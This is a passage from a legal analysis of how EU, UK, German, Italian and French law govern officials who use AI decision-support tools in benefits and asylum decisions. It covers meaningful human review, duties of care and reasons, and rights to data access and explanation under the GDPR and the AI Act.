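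The weaker reading is more convincing for a tool that an agency runs itself, because the Court's main reason for treating the credit score, rather than the bank's refusal, as the decision does not apply there. The Court also did not say that careful human review becomes irrelevant once reviewers usually agree with a machine. But many authorities divide the work between bodies. If a central government body calculates monthly incomes and sends the figures to municipal benefits offices, which refuse almost everyone above the limit, the situation is very close to *SCHUFA*. The central body would have difficulty arguing that it only prepares decisions.

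The broad concept of a decision may also cover tools that authorities describe as sorting aids. Between 2015 and 2020, the UK Home Office used a "visa streaming" tool that placed applicants in three risk levels, based partly on nationality. Officials gave applicants with higher risk ratings more scrutiny. According to Palmiotto, the Home Office defended the tool as a way to allocate applications, not decide them. It withdrew the tool before a court could rule on it. Even after *SCHUFA*, a challenger would have to show that the rating significantly affected applicants, for instance because officials refused most of those in the highest category. If officials examined each file properly and often granted those visas, the rating might still be discriminatory without being a decision under Article 22. Palmiotto therefore argues that the concept of an automated decision is too narrow to protect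 people on its own, and that lawyers should also ask which fundamental rights a tool affects.

### Individual review of passenger data

EU law on air passengers instead requires a human check of every match. Under a 2016 directive, airlines send booking data to national passenger information units, which compare it with databases and preset criteria to find people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. The unit must review each match individually "by non-automated means". In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), case C-817/19, the CJEU upheld the directive but interpreted it strictly.

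The Court had reason to insist on the review. According to European Commission figures it cited, individual review found that at least five out of six people the automated search identified in 2018 and 2019 were false matches.

Member states must give the reviewers clear and precise rules, with objective criteria for checking whether a match concerns someone who may be involved in such crimes and whether the processing discriminates. The unit must document its work so that others can verify its lawfulness. It may not pass on a match if the reviewers find nothing to support a reasonable suspicion. The authorities that receive a match must, where appropriate, prefer the result of the human review to the automated one.

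The judgment also rules out self-learning systems that change their own criteria or weights without human intervention. The Court was concerned that nobody might be able to tell why such a system had produced a match, which would defeat the purpose of the individual review. This goes further than the 2018 guidelines, which focus on the reviewer. An official with full authority and enough time may still be unable to review an output if the tool gives no usable reason for it.

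These requirements apply to passenger data and do not automatically extend to benefits or residence permits, but they clarify what a review involves. The reviewer must find grounds in the case itself, and a match alone is not enough. For the housing supplement, the official would have to establish from the documents that the applicant's regular income exceeds €1,200, which she could not do because they show €900.

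### The United Kingdom's statutory test

The UK kept the GDPR in national law when it left the EU, but has since rewritten the provision. Since February 2026, under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone who applies this test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. Ministers can make regulations on what does or does not count as meaningful involvement in particular kinds of case.

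The wording is close to the EU regulators' test, but the consequences of finding that a decision was automated differ. In the EU, the decision is unlawful unless an exception applies. In the UK, organisations may generally take such decisions if they tell the person affected and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Decisions that use sensitive data remain under tighter restrictions, closer to the EU's. A British benefits agency whose officials merely click "refuse" could therefore often comply by offering these safeguards, whereas an EU agency would also need a law that permits automated refusals.

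The Act does not define "meaningful". The Information Commissioner's guidance on AI and data protection, which predates the Act, says that reviewers should actively check a recommendation rather than apply it routinely. They should weigh it up and interpret it, consider all available input data and take additional factors into account. They should also have the authority and competence to go against it. The guidance warns that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with a system and cannot show that they have genuinely assessed its outputs. It identifies automation bias and a lack of interpretability as the main reasons a tool meant to support decisions can end up making them.

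The Home Office's summaries of asylum interviews are a difficult case for both versions of the test. The tool recommends no outcome, and an official who decides a claim from the summary alone may think hard about it, but she considers only the facts that the tool selected. If the summary left out something important, she would not have considered all the relevant data, yet it would be odd to call a refusal the tool's decision. It may be more accurate to say that a human decided on an inadequate basis, which is a matter for administrative law.

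### Three officials

Suppose three officials at the benefits agency use the same tool. One reads every file in full, checks the calculation and has agreed with every recommendation so far. Her review meets the regulators' test if she could have departed from the tool and would have done so if the file had called for it. Only the stronger reading of *SCHUFA* would treat the recommendations as automated decisions, which is strange here because she would also agree every time if the tool were always right.

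If a tool is wrong in 4 of every 100 cases and an official has agreed with it 1,000 times in a row, she has probably missed about 40 errors. She may not know a relevant rule, such as the one on back payments, in which case she lacks the competence to review those cases however long she spends on each file. Her rate of agreement cannot show whether her review is effective without information about the tool's errors.

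A colleague who agrees within seconds in the back-payment case cannot have opened the letter, so she has not considered all the relevant data, and the refusal is effectively automated. A quick decision is not always an automated one. If a pension applicant is plainly below the minimum age and the date of birth is on the screen, a few seconds may be enough. A caseworker may also have examined the file and written a proper assessment before it reached her. The caseworker's work would then count as the meaningful involvement, provided that it had real influence on the outcome. An agency that relies on this has to be able to show who examined the file.

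The last official reads the files but needs a manager's consent to override the tool. She has competence and information but lacks authority, so whether a human made the decision depends on the manager. If the manager looks at the file and readily agrees to well-founded overrides, the two together can change the outcome. If the manager refuses overrides as a matter of policy, as some did in Poland's job centres, the official's reading changes nothing and the decision is automated.

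Most real arrangements probably lie somewhere between these. The manager is willing to consent, but each request takes half an hour and a written justification, while accepting the tool's recommendation takes one click. The official will ask for consent when the tool is obviously wrong and accept its recommendation in doubtful cases. A rule that every refusal needs a second signature would be less of a problem, because it would not make disagreeing with the tool harder than agreeing. Where only overrides need consent, the agency should have to prove that officials request it and managers grant it, because otherwise officials have no authority in practice to change a decision.

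### The proposal to amend Article 22

Article 22 remains unchanged as of December 2026. The law that postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties did not amend it, but the European Commission proposed amending it in a separate measure, the Digital Omnibus, in November 2025. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights organisations, criticised the Commission for moving Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

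The member states have largely resisted that change. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reported that an early compromise text dropped it. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note from April, described a later version that keeps the prohibition and its limited exemptions but relaxes the exception for contracts. The recital in the Council's May draft, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), would let a company rely on that exception even if a human could also have made the decision. This could help a company like Uber but would make little difference to public authorities, which seldom decide under a contract. The recital also doesn't specify how much an official must do for her involvement to be meaningful.

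The Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026) that it had agreed its negotiating position on 21 October. Negotiations between the institutions can start only once the European Parliament has its own position, according to White in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv reported on 7 December, in *Digital Omnibus*, that Parliament had paused its talks after a split within its largest group, the centre-right EPP.

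## What administrative law requires of the deciding official

An official can play a real part in a decision, as Article 22 of the GDPR requires, and still decide unlawfully, because administrative law imposes its own duties on whoever decides. The official must exercise the power personally, examine the facts carefully and impartially, hear the affected person before deciding against them, and give reasons. These duties long predate AI and already apply, whatever happens to the AI Act's timetable or the proposal to amend Article 22.

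### Whom the duties bind

Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights gives everyone a right to good administration. This includes impartial and fair handling of a person's affairs within a reasonable time, a hearing before any individual measure that would adversely affect them, access to their file, and reasons for the decision. But Article 41 applies only to the EU's own institutions, bodies, offices and agencies, such as its asylum agency, so it does not bind a municipal benefits office.

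National authorities have similar duties under the general principles of EU law, through which the Court of Justice also protects most of these rights. Galetta and Hofmann (2023) point out in *Evolving AI-based automation* that these principles apply to member states as well as EU bodies. They apply to a member state only when it acts within the scope of EU law, for example when an official decides an asylum claim or demands customs duty. A decision on a housing supplement that exists only in national law generally falls outside that scope, so the applicant in the back-payment case would have to rely on her country's own administrative law. The basic duties there are much the same, but the exceptions vary.

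A 1991 judgment about a microscope shows how the duties work together. The Technical University of Munich wanted to import an electron microscope from Japan free of customs duty, which was allowed only if no European manufacturer made an equivalent. The European Commission refused on the advice of a group of experts, which it always followed because it had no other source of information. The Court declared the refusal invalid because nothing showed that the group's members had the technical knowledge to judge the microscope, the university had no opportunity to explain its needs to them, and the Commission did not give sufficient reasons. An agency that always follows a tool without ever having established how well it does the job is in much the same position as the Commission.

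### Exercising the power personally

If a law gives an official the power to make a decision, nobody else may exercise that power unless the law allows it. Open Rights Group's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026), a legal opinion by three barristers, describes the UK version of this rule, under which decision-makers must use independent judgment and may not abdicate their discretion or improperly delegate it. They also may not "fetter" their discretion by following a policy so rigidly that they stop considering whether a case calls for an exception. An instruction never to override a tool would be a clear example.

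How much this duty adds depends on whether the official has discretion. In the back-payment case she has none, since anyone with a monthly income below €1,200 is entitled to the supplement. If she copies the tool's €2,700 into the refusal, she gets the facts wrong but doesn't give up any discretion. Now suppose the agency has overpaid someone and may waive repayment in cases of hardship. The tool rates the hardship as low and recommends recovering the money. The official must form her own view of how repayment would affect this person. If she treats the rating as conclusive, the decision is unlawful even if recovery was one of the reasonable options.

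Galetta and Hofmann doubt that anyone can cleanly separate discretionary decisions from the rest. Terms such as "hardship" leave room for interpretation, and whoever programs a tool has to settle part of their meaning in advance. Galetta and Hofmann also argue that apparent automation bias may result from office procedure rather than psychology. An official who wants to depart from an output may have to search every database by hand and then justify the extra work, so she will do it only in exceptional cases. An authority can therefore take away most of its officials' discretion without telling them to follow the tool.

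### Examining the facts with care and impartiality

Under EU law, an authority must base its decision on all the information that might affect the result, and that information should be as complete, accurate, reliable and consistent as possible. English law similarly requires decision-makers to take reasonable steps to inform themselves, a duty named after the 1976 *Tameside* case. They must also take relevant considerations into account, and a material mistake of fact can make a decision unlawful.

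The official who never opens the employer's letter clearly breaches this duty, because the letter is in the file and decides the case. Her duty is less clear if the letter is missing. The application form shows €900 and the tool shows €2,700, and a careful official would ask about a threefold difference. But if the applicant had left the income field blank and the bank had labelled the €1,800 "salary", nothing in the file would have given her a reason to ask. She could then have examined the file carefully and still got the result wrong, and the applicant would have to object to get the error corrected.

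Under section 24 of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, authorities investigate the facts on their own initiative and must consider those that favour the person concerned. If they use automatic systems to issue decisions, they must also take into account relevant information the person provides that the automated procedure would not pick up. The employer's letter in the back-payment case is such information.

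An impartial official cannot start by assuming that the tool is right. If she looks only for signs of a sham marriage in the file of a couple rated red, she is not examining it impartially, however long she spends on it. Galetta and Hofmann think that tools could also make administration more impartial, because a fixed set of rules treats like cases alike where many officials might not. This is an advantage when the rules are correct, but the benefits tool treats everyone with back pay alike and gets all their cases wrong.

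### Hearing the person first

In a 2014 customs case that Galetta and Hofmann discuss, the Court of Justice insisted that people have the right to be heard before any decision that could adversely affect them. Authorities with many cases would often prefer to hear people only afterwards, and the Dutch government argued for this because the very large number of payment demands would make prior hearings inefficient. The Court added that a breach of the right leads to annulment only if the outcome could have been different without the breach.

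The right to be heard covers the evidence on which the authority relies, so letting someone fill in a form is not always enough. The housing applicant stated her earnings when she applied, before anyone had calculated the figure of €2,700. If EU principles governed her case, the agency would probably have to put that figure to her before refusing. Writing to her "We calculate your income in March as €2,700. Is this correct?" would almost certainly have prevented the mistake. She would also easily pass the test for annulment, since her answer would have changed the result.

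A hearing also requires the authority to consider what the person says. In a 2012 judgment on an Irish asylum case, the Court held that the authority must pay due attention to the person's statements and examine them carefully and impartially. Even a long interview is therefore not a proper hearing if nobody who takes part in the decision considers what the person said.

AI could make hearings easier to provide. Galetta and Hofmann suggest that a tool could quickly draft a decision, which would leave more time for a hearing and give the person something specific to respond to. However, the official might become attached to the draft and treat the person's response as an obstacle.

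### Giving reasons, and how full they must be

The person affected by a decision must be able to understand why the authority made it and whether she has grounds to challenge it, and a court must be able to review it. Lawyers disagree about whether the use of AI raises this standard.

Some argue that the standard for explaining human decisions should also apply when authorities use algorithms, and they distinguish a legal explanation from a causal one. Suppose a Danish municipality refuses to compensate a parent for earnings lost while caring for a sick child. The law covers "serious, chronic or long-term illness", and the municipality decides that this child's illness does not qualify. The parent needs to know which facts about the illness the municipality relied on, how it interprets "serious", and how it applied that interpretation to the facts. Nobody expects the municipality to describe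 the caseworker's brain activity or education, and on this view it need not describe an algorithm's weights either. The standard is still demanding, because reasons must be truthful, cover the whole decision and go into more detail when the consequences are grave or the authority has wide discretion. An authority may not use a tool if doing so leaves it unable to give such reasons.

Supporters of this position have proposed a check modelled on the Turing test. An official and an algorithm each draft a decision on the same case, and a senior official finalises the more convincing draft without knowing which is which. The proposal predates language models that could write fluent official letters. A model can now write a refusal that reads just like a caseworker's and cites a monthly income of €2,700. A senior official who compares the two drafts without checking that figure against the bank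 statement may well choose the wrong one, so the procedure tests the facts only if she also reads the file.

Galetta and Hofmann argue that an authority must give fuller reasons when it has used AI. It should disclose that it used a tool, which information the tool took into account, how the tool processed that information and how the output influenced the decision. They argue this partly because the probabilities in AI systems do not work like human reasoning about causes, so a reader cannot fill in missing steps as she might with a human decision. They also worry about software that generates a plausible justification for an output afterwards, because the stated reasons might then differ from what produced the result. They connect reasons to the duty of careful examination, since a court cannot check whether an authority considered all the relevant information if no record shows what information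 the tool used.

Galetta and Hofmann do not ask for the source code either, and they doubt that a general account of a system helps anyone understand their own case. The two sides still disagree about whether the letter must say how the tool handled the recipient's data. The figure of €2,700 alone is enough for the housing applicant, but someone with twelve deposits from three employers could not tell from the total which deposits the agency had wrongly counted. That person would need to know that the tool had added up every deposit on the statement.

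The fuller standard is therefore more convincing for tools that supply a fact on which the decision rests, such as an income or the probable origin of a dialect, than for tools that only find documents. If an official uses a search tool to find the employer's letter and then reads it, her reasons should be about the letter. A standard paragraph about AI in every notice would add length and very little information.

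*Reasoned A(I)dministration*, a paper on EU bodies that use AI to inform their decisions, concludes that the existing duty to give reasons is a useful starting point but leaves several aspects unclear. It also concludes that neither the data protection rules for EU institutions nor the AI Act, then still a draft, filled these gaps. The final Act added an individual right to an explanation, which is separate from the authority's duty to give reasons.

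### Automated decisions in Germany, Italy and France

Germany regulates full automation by type of decision. Section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, allows a fully automated decision only if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. The separate code for social benefits is looser. Section 31a of its tenth book permits full automation as long as there is no reason for an official to deal with the individual case. An employer's letter explaining an unusual payment would be such a reason, but the system would first have to detect it.

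Neither section governs a tool that only supports an official. Two older exceptions in the Administrative Procedure Act do, and they weaken the position of the person affected. An authority that issues decisions "with the help of automatic equipment" may omit the prior hearing required by section 28 and the written reasons required by section 39 if the circumstances of the case do not call for them. Legislators wrote these exceptions in the 1970s with mass notices in mind. Applying them to a language model that evaluates evidence would be perverse, because the tool's mistakes make a hearing and reasons more necessary. Courts could refuse to apply them on that ground, since the exceptions depend on the circumstances of the case.

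Italy's Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, developed its rules on automated decisions in disputes over teachers' postings. The education ministry had used an algorithm that sent some teachers far from home, regardless of their stated preferences, and they could not find out why. In judgment 2270 of April 2019, the court welcomed automation for large numbers of standardised decisions. But it treated the algorithm itself as an administrative act, so the authority must be able to explain the algorithm's rules in terms that people and judges can understand, and judges can review those rules fully.

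In judgment 8472 of December 2019, the court accepted algorithms for discretionary decisions as well and set out three principles. People must be able to know that an automated process concerns them and understand its logic, even if the supplier wants secrecy. The algorithm must not discriminate. It must also not be the only basis for the decision, so someone must be able to check, validate or refute the result. Galetta and Hofmann consider this case law instructive because it stops AI from fully replacing the official.

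Italian legislators have since adopted the court's approach. The 2023 public procurement code includes the three principles, and Article 14 of Law 132 of 2025, Italy's general law on AI, addresses decision support directly. Public authorities may use AI only as an aid, and the official keeps the power to decide and sole responsibility for the decision. This formally protects the official's authority, but it also makes her responsible for decisions based on a tool she may have had no way to check.

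French law lets a public authority base some administrative decisions solely on an algorithm, provided the authority controls the system. The Constitutional Council upheld this law in decision 2018-765 DC of June 2018. The authority must disclose that it used the algorithm and explain its main characteristics on request. The algorithm may not process sensitive data, and the authority may not rely on it alone when deciding an appeal. The authority must also understand the system and its changes well enough to explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how it worked in her case. An algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and validation therefore cannot be the sole basis of a decision.

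The Court of Justice made a similar statement about self-learning systems in its 2022 judgment on air passenger data. Galetta and Hofmann read it as excluding only technology that leaves people without the information they need to review an output. The French condition is also narrow. Most language models would pass the test for self-revision, because the developer updates them and they do not change their own rules while in use, but they would be hard to explain in the detail required. Neither condition applies directly if an official makes the final decision.

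In a later French case, universities used algorithms to help rank applicants from the national admissions platform Parcoursup, but committees made the decisions. In April 2020 the Constitutional Council required each university to publish, after the admissions round, the criteria it had applied and how far it had used algorithms. This helps the public understand the procedure, but a rejected applicant cannot learn from it whether the committee looked at her file.

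### When an asylum official reads only the summary

The UK Home Office's tool for summarising asylum interviews tests all four duties. Suppose a claimant says, on page 41 of her transcript, that the police came to her brother's house last month to look for her, but the summary omits this. The official deciding the claim did not conduct the interview and reads only the summary. She refuses the claim because nothing in the summary suggests that the police are still interested in the claimant.

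The official has not obviously surrendered her discretion, since the tool recommended no outcome. The Open Rights Group opinion takes the same view of the Home Office's tools in general in a footnote. The barristers find no abdication or delegation on the facts known to them, because officials appear to use the tools as an aid. They add that this could change depending on how officials use the tools in practice.

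Asylum decisions in the UK attract especially strict review, and the official's reasoning must show that she properly considered every factor that might favour the claimant. In a legal opinion, barristers argue that it is not enough for an AI tool to have taken a factor into account if the official has not considered it herself. The barristers see no problem if officials read all the source material and use an AI summary only as an aid. If officials rely on the summary instead, and it has left out something relevant, they risk acting irrationally in the legal sense and basing the decision on a material mistake of fact.

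The law has long allowed decision-makers to use summaries. Ministers rely on briefings from civil servants, and no court expects them to read every page. But in *Peko-Wallsend* (1986), the High Court of Australia found that a minister had decided a land claim unlawfully because his department's briefing omitted a mining company's correction of a key fact. The English Court of Appeal drew on that judgment in 2005. A decision-maker may therefore rely on a summary, but her decision may be unlawful if the summary omits something important, whether a colleague or a language model wrote it.

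That risk is considerable here. After the tool went live, 22% of sampled summaries failed a first check. The Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that 30 of the 56 summaries examined at a second stage failed. Without the marking criteria, these figures do not show how many summaries omitted something that could change a decision.

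As for the hearing, the claimant had her interview, and she or her lawyer can get the transcript, but the official who decided her claim never considered an important part of what she said. The barristers conclude that fairness entitles claimants to know that the Home Office is using AI on their claims and how, and to receive the summaries. They call the failure to inform claimants "likely to be unlawful". The opinion mostly describes legal risks that depend on how officials work, although The Independent reported that finding as a verdict on the Home Office's use of AI as a whole.

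In reply to a freedom-of-information request that the opinion quotes, the Home Office said it would not tell claimants about the tool because it is an additional aid and officials must still review the full transcript. That position is reasonable if officials do review the transcript, since authorities do not normally send people their staff's working notes for comment. But if some officials rely on the summary instead, they are using it as the evidence for their decision, and there is a strong case for showing it to the claimant.

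The refusal letter in this example would probably meet the ordinary standard for reasons. It tells the claimant, whose lawyer can answer with page 41 on appeal, that the official saw no continuing police interest. It does not reveal that the official never read that page. The fuller reasons that Galetta and Hofmann want would disclose that she relied on the summary, so the lawyer could also challenge how she reached the decision.

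The Home Office has answered its critics by saying that officials decide and the tools only assist. Its spokesperson said in October 2026 that the tools "cannot be used in isolation", according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). This could mean that the software prevents officials from relying on the tools alone, or only that the rules forbid it. The barristers had no information about any technical barrier. Norris told Parliament in June that AI provides information "that can further inform choices". This is a fair description of a summary, and it means that an omission from one could affect a decision. None of the eleven officials the Home Office interviewed in the pilot thought that the summaries had influenced their decisions, but that is a small sample, and people are poor judges of what has influenced them.

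Given the time savings, the barristers suspect that officials do not read everything. They also complain that they found no clear guidance requiring officials to consider all the source material, although the freedom-of-information reply they quote does state that requirement for transcripts. Evidence that officials comply is missing. The opinion recommends technical measures that compel officials to view the source material, references that show where each point comes from, and an audit trail of each step.

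Similar duties would apply to an asylum authority in the EU, even if the tool were exempt from the AI Act's high-risk rules. Johari (2026) argues that the ban on returning people to persecution already imposes procedural requirements on any authority that uses AI to establish the facts of an asylum claim, and that the delay to the AI Act does not suspend them. Unlike a search tool, which points to existing passages, a language model rewrites the testimony, so an official who has read only its summary has not read the claimant's own account.

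No court has yet ruled on the Home Office's tools. The Open Rights Group told WIRED that the UK's borders inspector has asked it for more information while choosing next year's inspections. An inspection could establish whether officials open the transcripts before they decide, if the Home Office's systems record when transcripts are opened.

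## What the concerned person is entitled to know and to challenge

European law gives a benefits applicant several rights to find out how an authority reached a decision about her. Most of them apply only on request, so she first needs to know or suspect that the authority used a decision-support tool.

### Notice that the authority used AI

Article 26(11) of the AI Act requires deployers to tell people that they are subject to a high-risk system. This duty covers systems that "make decisions or assist in making decisions", so the benefits agency must give notice even if an official studies every file. A recital adds that the notice should state the system's purpose and the type of decision, and mention the right to an explanation.

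The article does not specify when the notice must arrive. If the agency puts it in the refusal letter, the applicant can still object, but the mistake has already been made. A sentence on the application form would reach her earlier, but it would have to be general because the tool would not have calculated anything yet.

The AI Act's duty to notify people starts with the other high-risk duties in December 2027, though it can start as late as August 2030 for public-sector tools already in service by then. Until the duty applies, the main EU rule on notice is in the GDPR, which requires organisations to tell people about automated decisions as defined in Article 22. An agency that believes its officials play a real part in its decisions will not think it owes this notice, so if an official merely clicks "refuse", the applicant is not told that the decision was automated.

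### The file and the personal data in it

The right of access to the file, like the right to a hearing, rests on EU or national law, depending on the authority and the case. In *Ispas*, a 2017 case about Romanian tax, the Court of Justice held that people must be able to obtain, on request, the documents and information in the file that the authority considered when it decided. The authority can refuse only if a public interest justifies it. If an official relied on an AI system's output, the person would seem to be entitled to request that output too.

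National rules can be narrower. Germany's Administrative Procedure Act excludes draft decisions and work that directly prepares them from file access until the procedure ends. If an agency puts its tool's recommendation in that category, the applicant cannot see it in time to prevent a refusal. Access to the file also does not help if the agency keeps the output only in the tool's database.

The GDPR fills part of this gap. Article 15 lets anyone obtain a copy of the personal data an organisation holds on them, wherever it stores the data and whether or not a machine made the decision. A monthly income of €2,700 recorded under the applicant's name is personal data, even though the tool produced it. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about a credit check, the Court of Justice of the European Union treated a credit profile that a company had generated itself as data the person could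 request.

In a 2014 judgment on Dutch residence permits, the Court held that the facts about an applicant in an official's internal memo were personal data but the legal analysis was not. The agency might therefore withhold the recommendation to refuse but disclose the €2,700 figure and the two deposits behind it, and the figure is all she needs in this case.

An asylum seeker in the EU could use the same right of access if a language model had summarised her interview. The summary consists largely of her personal data, so she could ask for a copy even if the tool were exempt from the AI Act's high-risk rules and an official had decided her claim carefully. National law may restrict access in some cases. If she got the summary, she would quickly notice if it left out, for example, a police visit to her brother's house.

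Under the GDPR, the authority has one month to answer a request and can take two more if the request is complex. An objection may also be due within a month, so counsel would be wise to object first and add the detailed grounds once the data arrive.

### What counts as meaningful information

For automated decisions, Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 27 February 2025) is the leading judgment on what that phrase means.

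A mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet found her insufficiently creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her a score and said it had weighted certain socio-demographic data about her equally. Oddly, this information suggested that her credit was very good. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had not told her enough, but the firm disclosed nothing more and the city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling.

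She went back to court, where an expert set out what the company should disclose, including the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data produced the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the company's answer.

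The Court of Justice of the European Union did not adopt this list. It held that she was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. The Court derived this mainly from the purpose of the right, which is to help people understand the reasons for an automated decision so that they can properly use their rights under Article 22 to comment on it and contest it. The explanation must therefore be concise and easy to understand, and it must show which of her data the system used. An organisation cannot avoid this duty by arguing that its system is too complex.

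A complex formula and a detailed description of every step both fail this test, because neither is concise or intelligible enough. The expert's list would have given the woman a lot of material but might have left her with no idea why she was refused. An explanation can still include simple arithmetic, because the Court's objection is to complexity. The benefits tool adds up deposits, so "We added €900 and €1,800 and treated the total as your monthly income" would be an excellent explanation.

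For profiling, the Court suggested that it might be sufficient to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. How useful this is depends on which data the authority varies. "You would have qualified with an income below €1,200" is true but only repeats the rule, so it gives the applicant no reason to contest the decision. "You would have qualified without the €1,800 deposit" does, because it identifies the error. The Court did not specify which kind of statement an authority must provide.

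The Austrian court had also asked whether the information must be full enough for the person to check that it is true. The Court did not require that she be able to verify the explanation herself. She can, however, check the accuracy of her own data through the general right of access, and the company must explain why the result it told her differed from the one it used. Anyone who suspects that an explanation is false will often need the data protection authority or a court to investigate.

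The Court requires an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied", which could be a serious problem for authorities that use language models to make automated decisions. Galetta and Hofmann feared that an authority would pass on a justification that the model wrote after the decision. Such a justification would be intelligible to the applicant, but it would not necessarily describe how the decision was made.

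The ruling concerns decisions that count as automated under Article 22(1). The GDPR requires information about the logic "at least" in those cases, so authorities may explain it in other cases but are hardly obliged to. If an official played a meaningful part, the applicant can still obtain the €2,700 figure, but she has no clear right under Article 15(1)(h) to learn how the tool produced it. She also cannot easily tell whether her decision counts as automated, because that depends on what the official did before signing. Counsel can reasonably ask the agency to show that the official's part was meaningful, as the Dutch court required of Uber.

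### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret, and Austrian law generally denied people access to information that would reveal one. The Court held that EU law does not allow this general exclusion, because someone has to weigh the interests in each case.

If the organisation believes that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give that information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. Drawing on an earlier case, the Court explained that judges may order full or partial disclosure as long as it does not go beyond what the person needs to use her rights under Article 47 of the Charter. Protecting secrets may reduce what she receives, but she should still be told something.

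In public administration, the trade secret usually belongs to the tool's provider. A confidentiality clause does not by itself settle what an agency must disclose, and the agency should make sure when it buys a tool that it can obtain whatever a regulator or judge may demand. Secrecy should seldom matter in a case like the back-payment refusal. The provider may have good reason to protect its code, but the applicant only needs to know that the tool counts every deposit as income, which seems to have little commercial value as a secret.

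### An explanation under Article 86

Article 86 of the AI Act is better suited to decision support because it does not require the decision to be automated. An affected person can require the deployer to explain the main elements of its decision and "the role of the AI system in the decision-making procedure", according to *Article 86* on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk.

The right covers high-risk systems listed in Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure. The deployer must have decided "on the basis of the output", and the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Whether the effects are harmful depends on her own view, so an agency should not be able to refuse merely because it disagrees.

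How much the tool must have contributed to the decision is less clear. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's page *Article 86* presents the article alongside recital 171, which describes decisions "based mainly upon the output". The refusal of the housing supplement qualifies under either wording, since the €2,700 was the only ground. An asylum decision that used dialect scores might not qualify under the recital's wording if the official also weighed the interview and the applicant's documents. The applicant would then get no explanation of evidence that counted against her. The article does not contain the word "mainly", and recitals cannot override the articles they introduce, so the argument for the wider reading is stronger.

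The Act does not define the system's "role". At a minimum, an explanation should include the tool's output in the case, the stage at which the tool produced it, and what the official did with it. An applicant who reads "The tool calculated your income as €2,700, and the official adopted this figure" can see where the mistake came from and that nobody corrected it, but she would learn almost nothing from "An AI system supported the processing of your application".

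*Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues for a considerably fuller explanation, covering the system's purpose, the specific data and other inputs, and how they led to the outcome. The explanation should also enable people to recognise breaches of the Act, such as a lack of effective human oversight or the use of biased data, so that they can complain to the market surveillance authority under Article 85. The part about oversight fits the Act's wording well, because describing a tool's role in a procedure requires describing what the official did. A right to know a system's role in one decision is harder to read as including a duty to discuss training data or validation.

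Even on BEUC's reading, the right has gaps. It does not cover tools that are exempt from the high-risk rules because they only do preparatory work or summarise, or programs too simple to count as AI. EU or national law may create further exceptions. The article sets no deadline for the answer, and the Act sets no maximum fine for breaching it, so penalties depend on national law. The article also gives the person no claim against the provider, who may be the only one able to explain an odd output.

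Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. BEUC takes this to mean that the GDPR's right to an explanation comes first where it is available. In practice, people would then use Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR for automated decisions and Article 86 for decisions in which an official took a real part. A lawyer who does not yet know which type of decision is involved should cite both. IAPP's *A view from Brussels* (2026) reported in June that the Commission and the European Data Protection Board were preparing joint guidelines on how the two laws interact.

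### Whether Article 86 applies yet

Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date under *Article 113*, which makes no exception for it. When the European Parliament and Council postponed the high-risk rules in July 2026, they moved only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, so the delay does not cover Article 86, which is in Chapter IX.

This probably makes little difference for the tools now in use. Article 86 covers "high-risk" systems, but Article 6, which makes the systems in Annex III high-risk, is among the postponed provisions. Counsel could answer that the Annex describes the systems clearly enough without it. Article 111(2), the transitional rule that gives existing public-sector tools until August 2030 to comply, is a more serious obstacle because it refers to "this Regulation" and not only to the postponed duties. Taken literally, that includes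 Article 86, and every tool in use today counts as existing.

An agency that refuses an Article 86 request about an existing tool today would probably win, because the wording of Article 111(2) is fairly plain. There is still a case for a narrower reading. Lawmakers justified the delay by the lack of technical standards and national authorities, but an agency can explain how it used a tool without either. In addition, the recital on existing systems deals with design and certification.

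The Court of Justice has received at least two cases that raise Article 86. In C-806/24, a Bulgarian telecoms company is suing a customer over unpaid bills, and he argues that he is entitled to an explanation because the company calculates its fees automatically. The Bulgarian court sent 17 questions, according to Inside Global Tech's *CJEU Receives Questions on the AI Act Relating to Automated Decision-Making* (2025). In *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, Smith (2026) wrote in May that neither this case nor the other, C-245/25, could succeed on Article 86 yet. Apart from timing, the Bulgarian case has the problem that calculating phone bills does not obviously match any use in Annex III.

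### Objecting and going to court

The applicant's objection does not depend on any of these requests. She can send the employer's letter again and point out that the €1,800 was back pay. She can also ask the agency to correct its data under Article 16 of the GDPR, because the €2,700 it treated as her monthly income was the total of her deposits. A correction would not automatically reverse the refusal, so she should object as well. If the decision was lawfully automated, she can also insist that a person reconsider it.

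Article 47 of the Charter guarantees anyone whose rights under EU law have been violated an effective remedy before an independent court, with legal aid if they need it for access to justice. If the housing supplement exists only in national law, her claim to the money rests on national guarantees and the European Convention on Human Rights. But her GDPR rights are EU rights, so Article 47 applies if the agency denies her access to her data.

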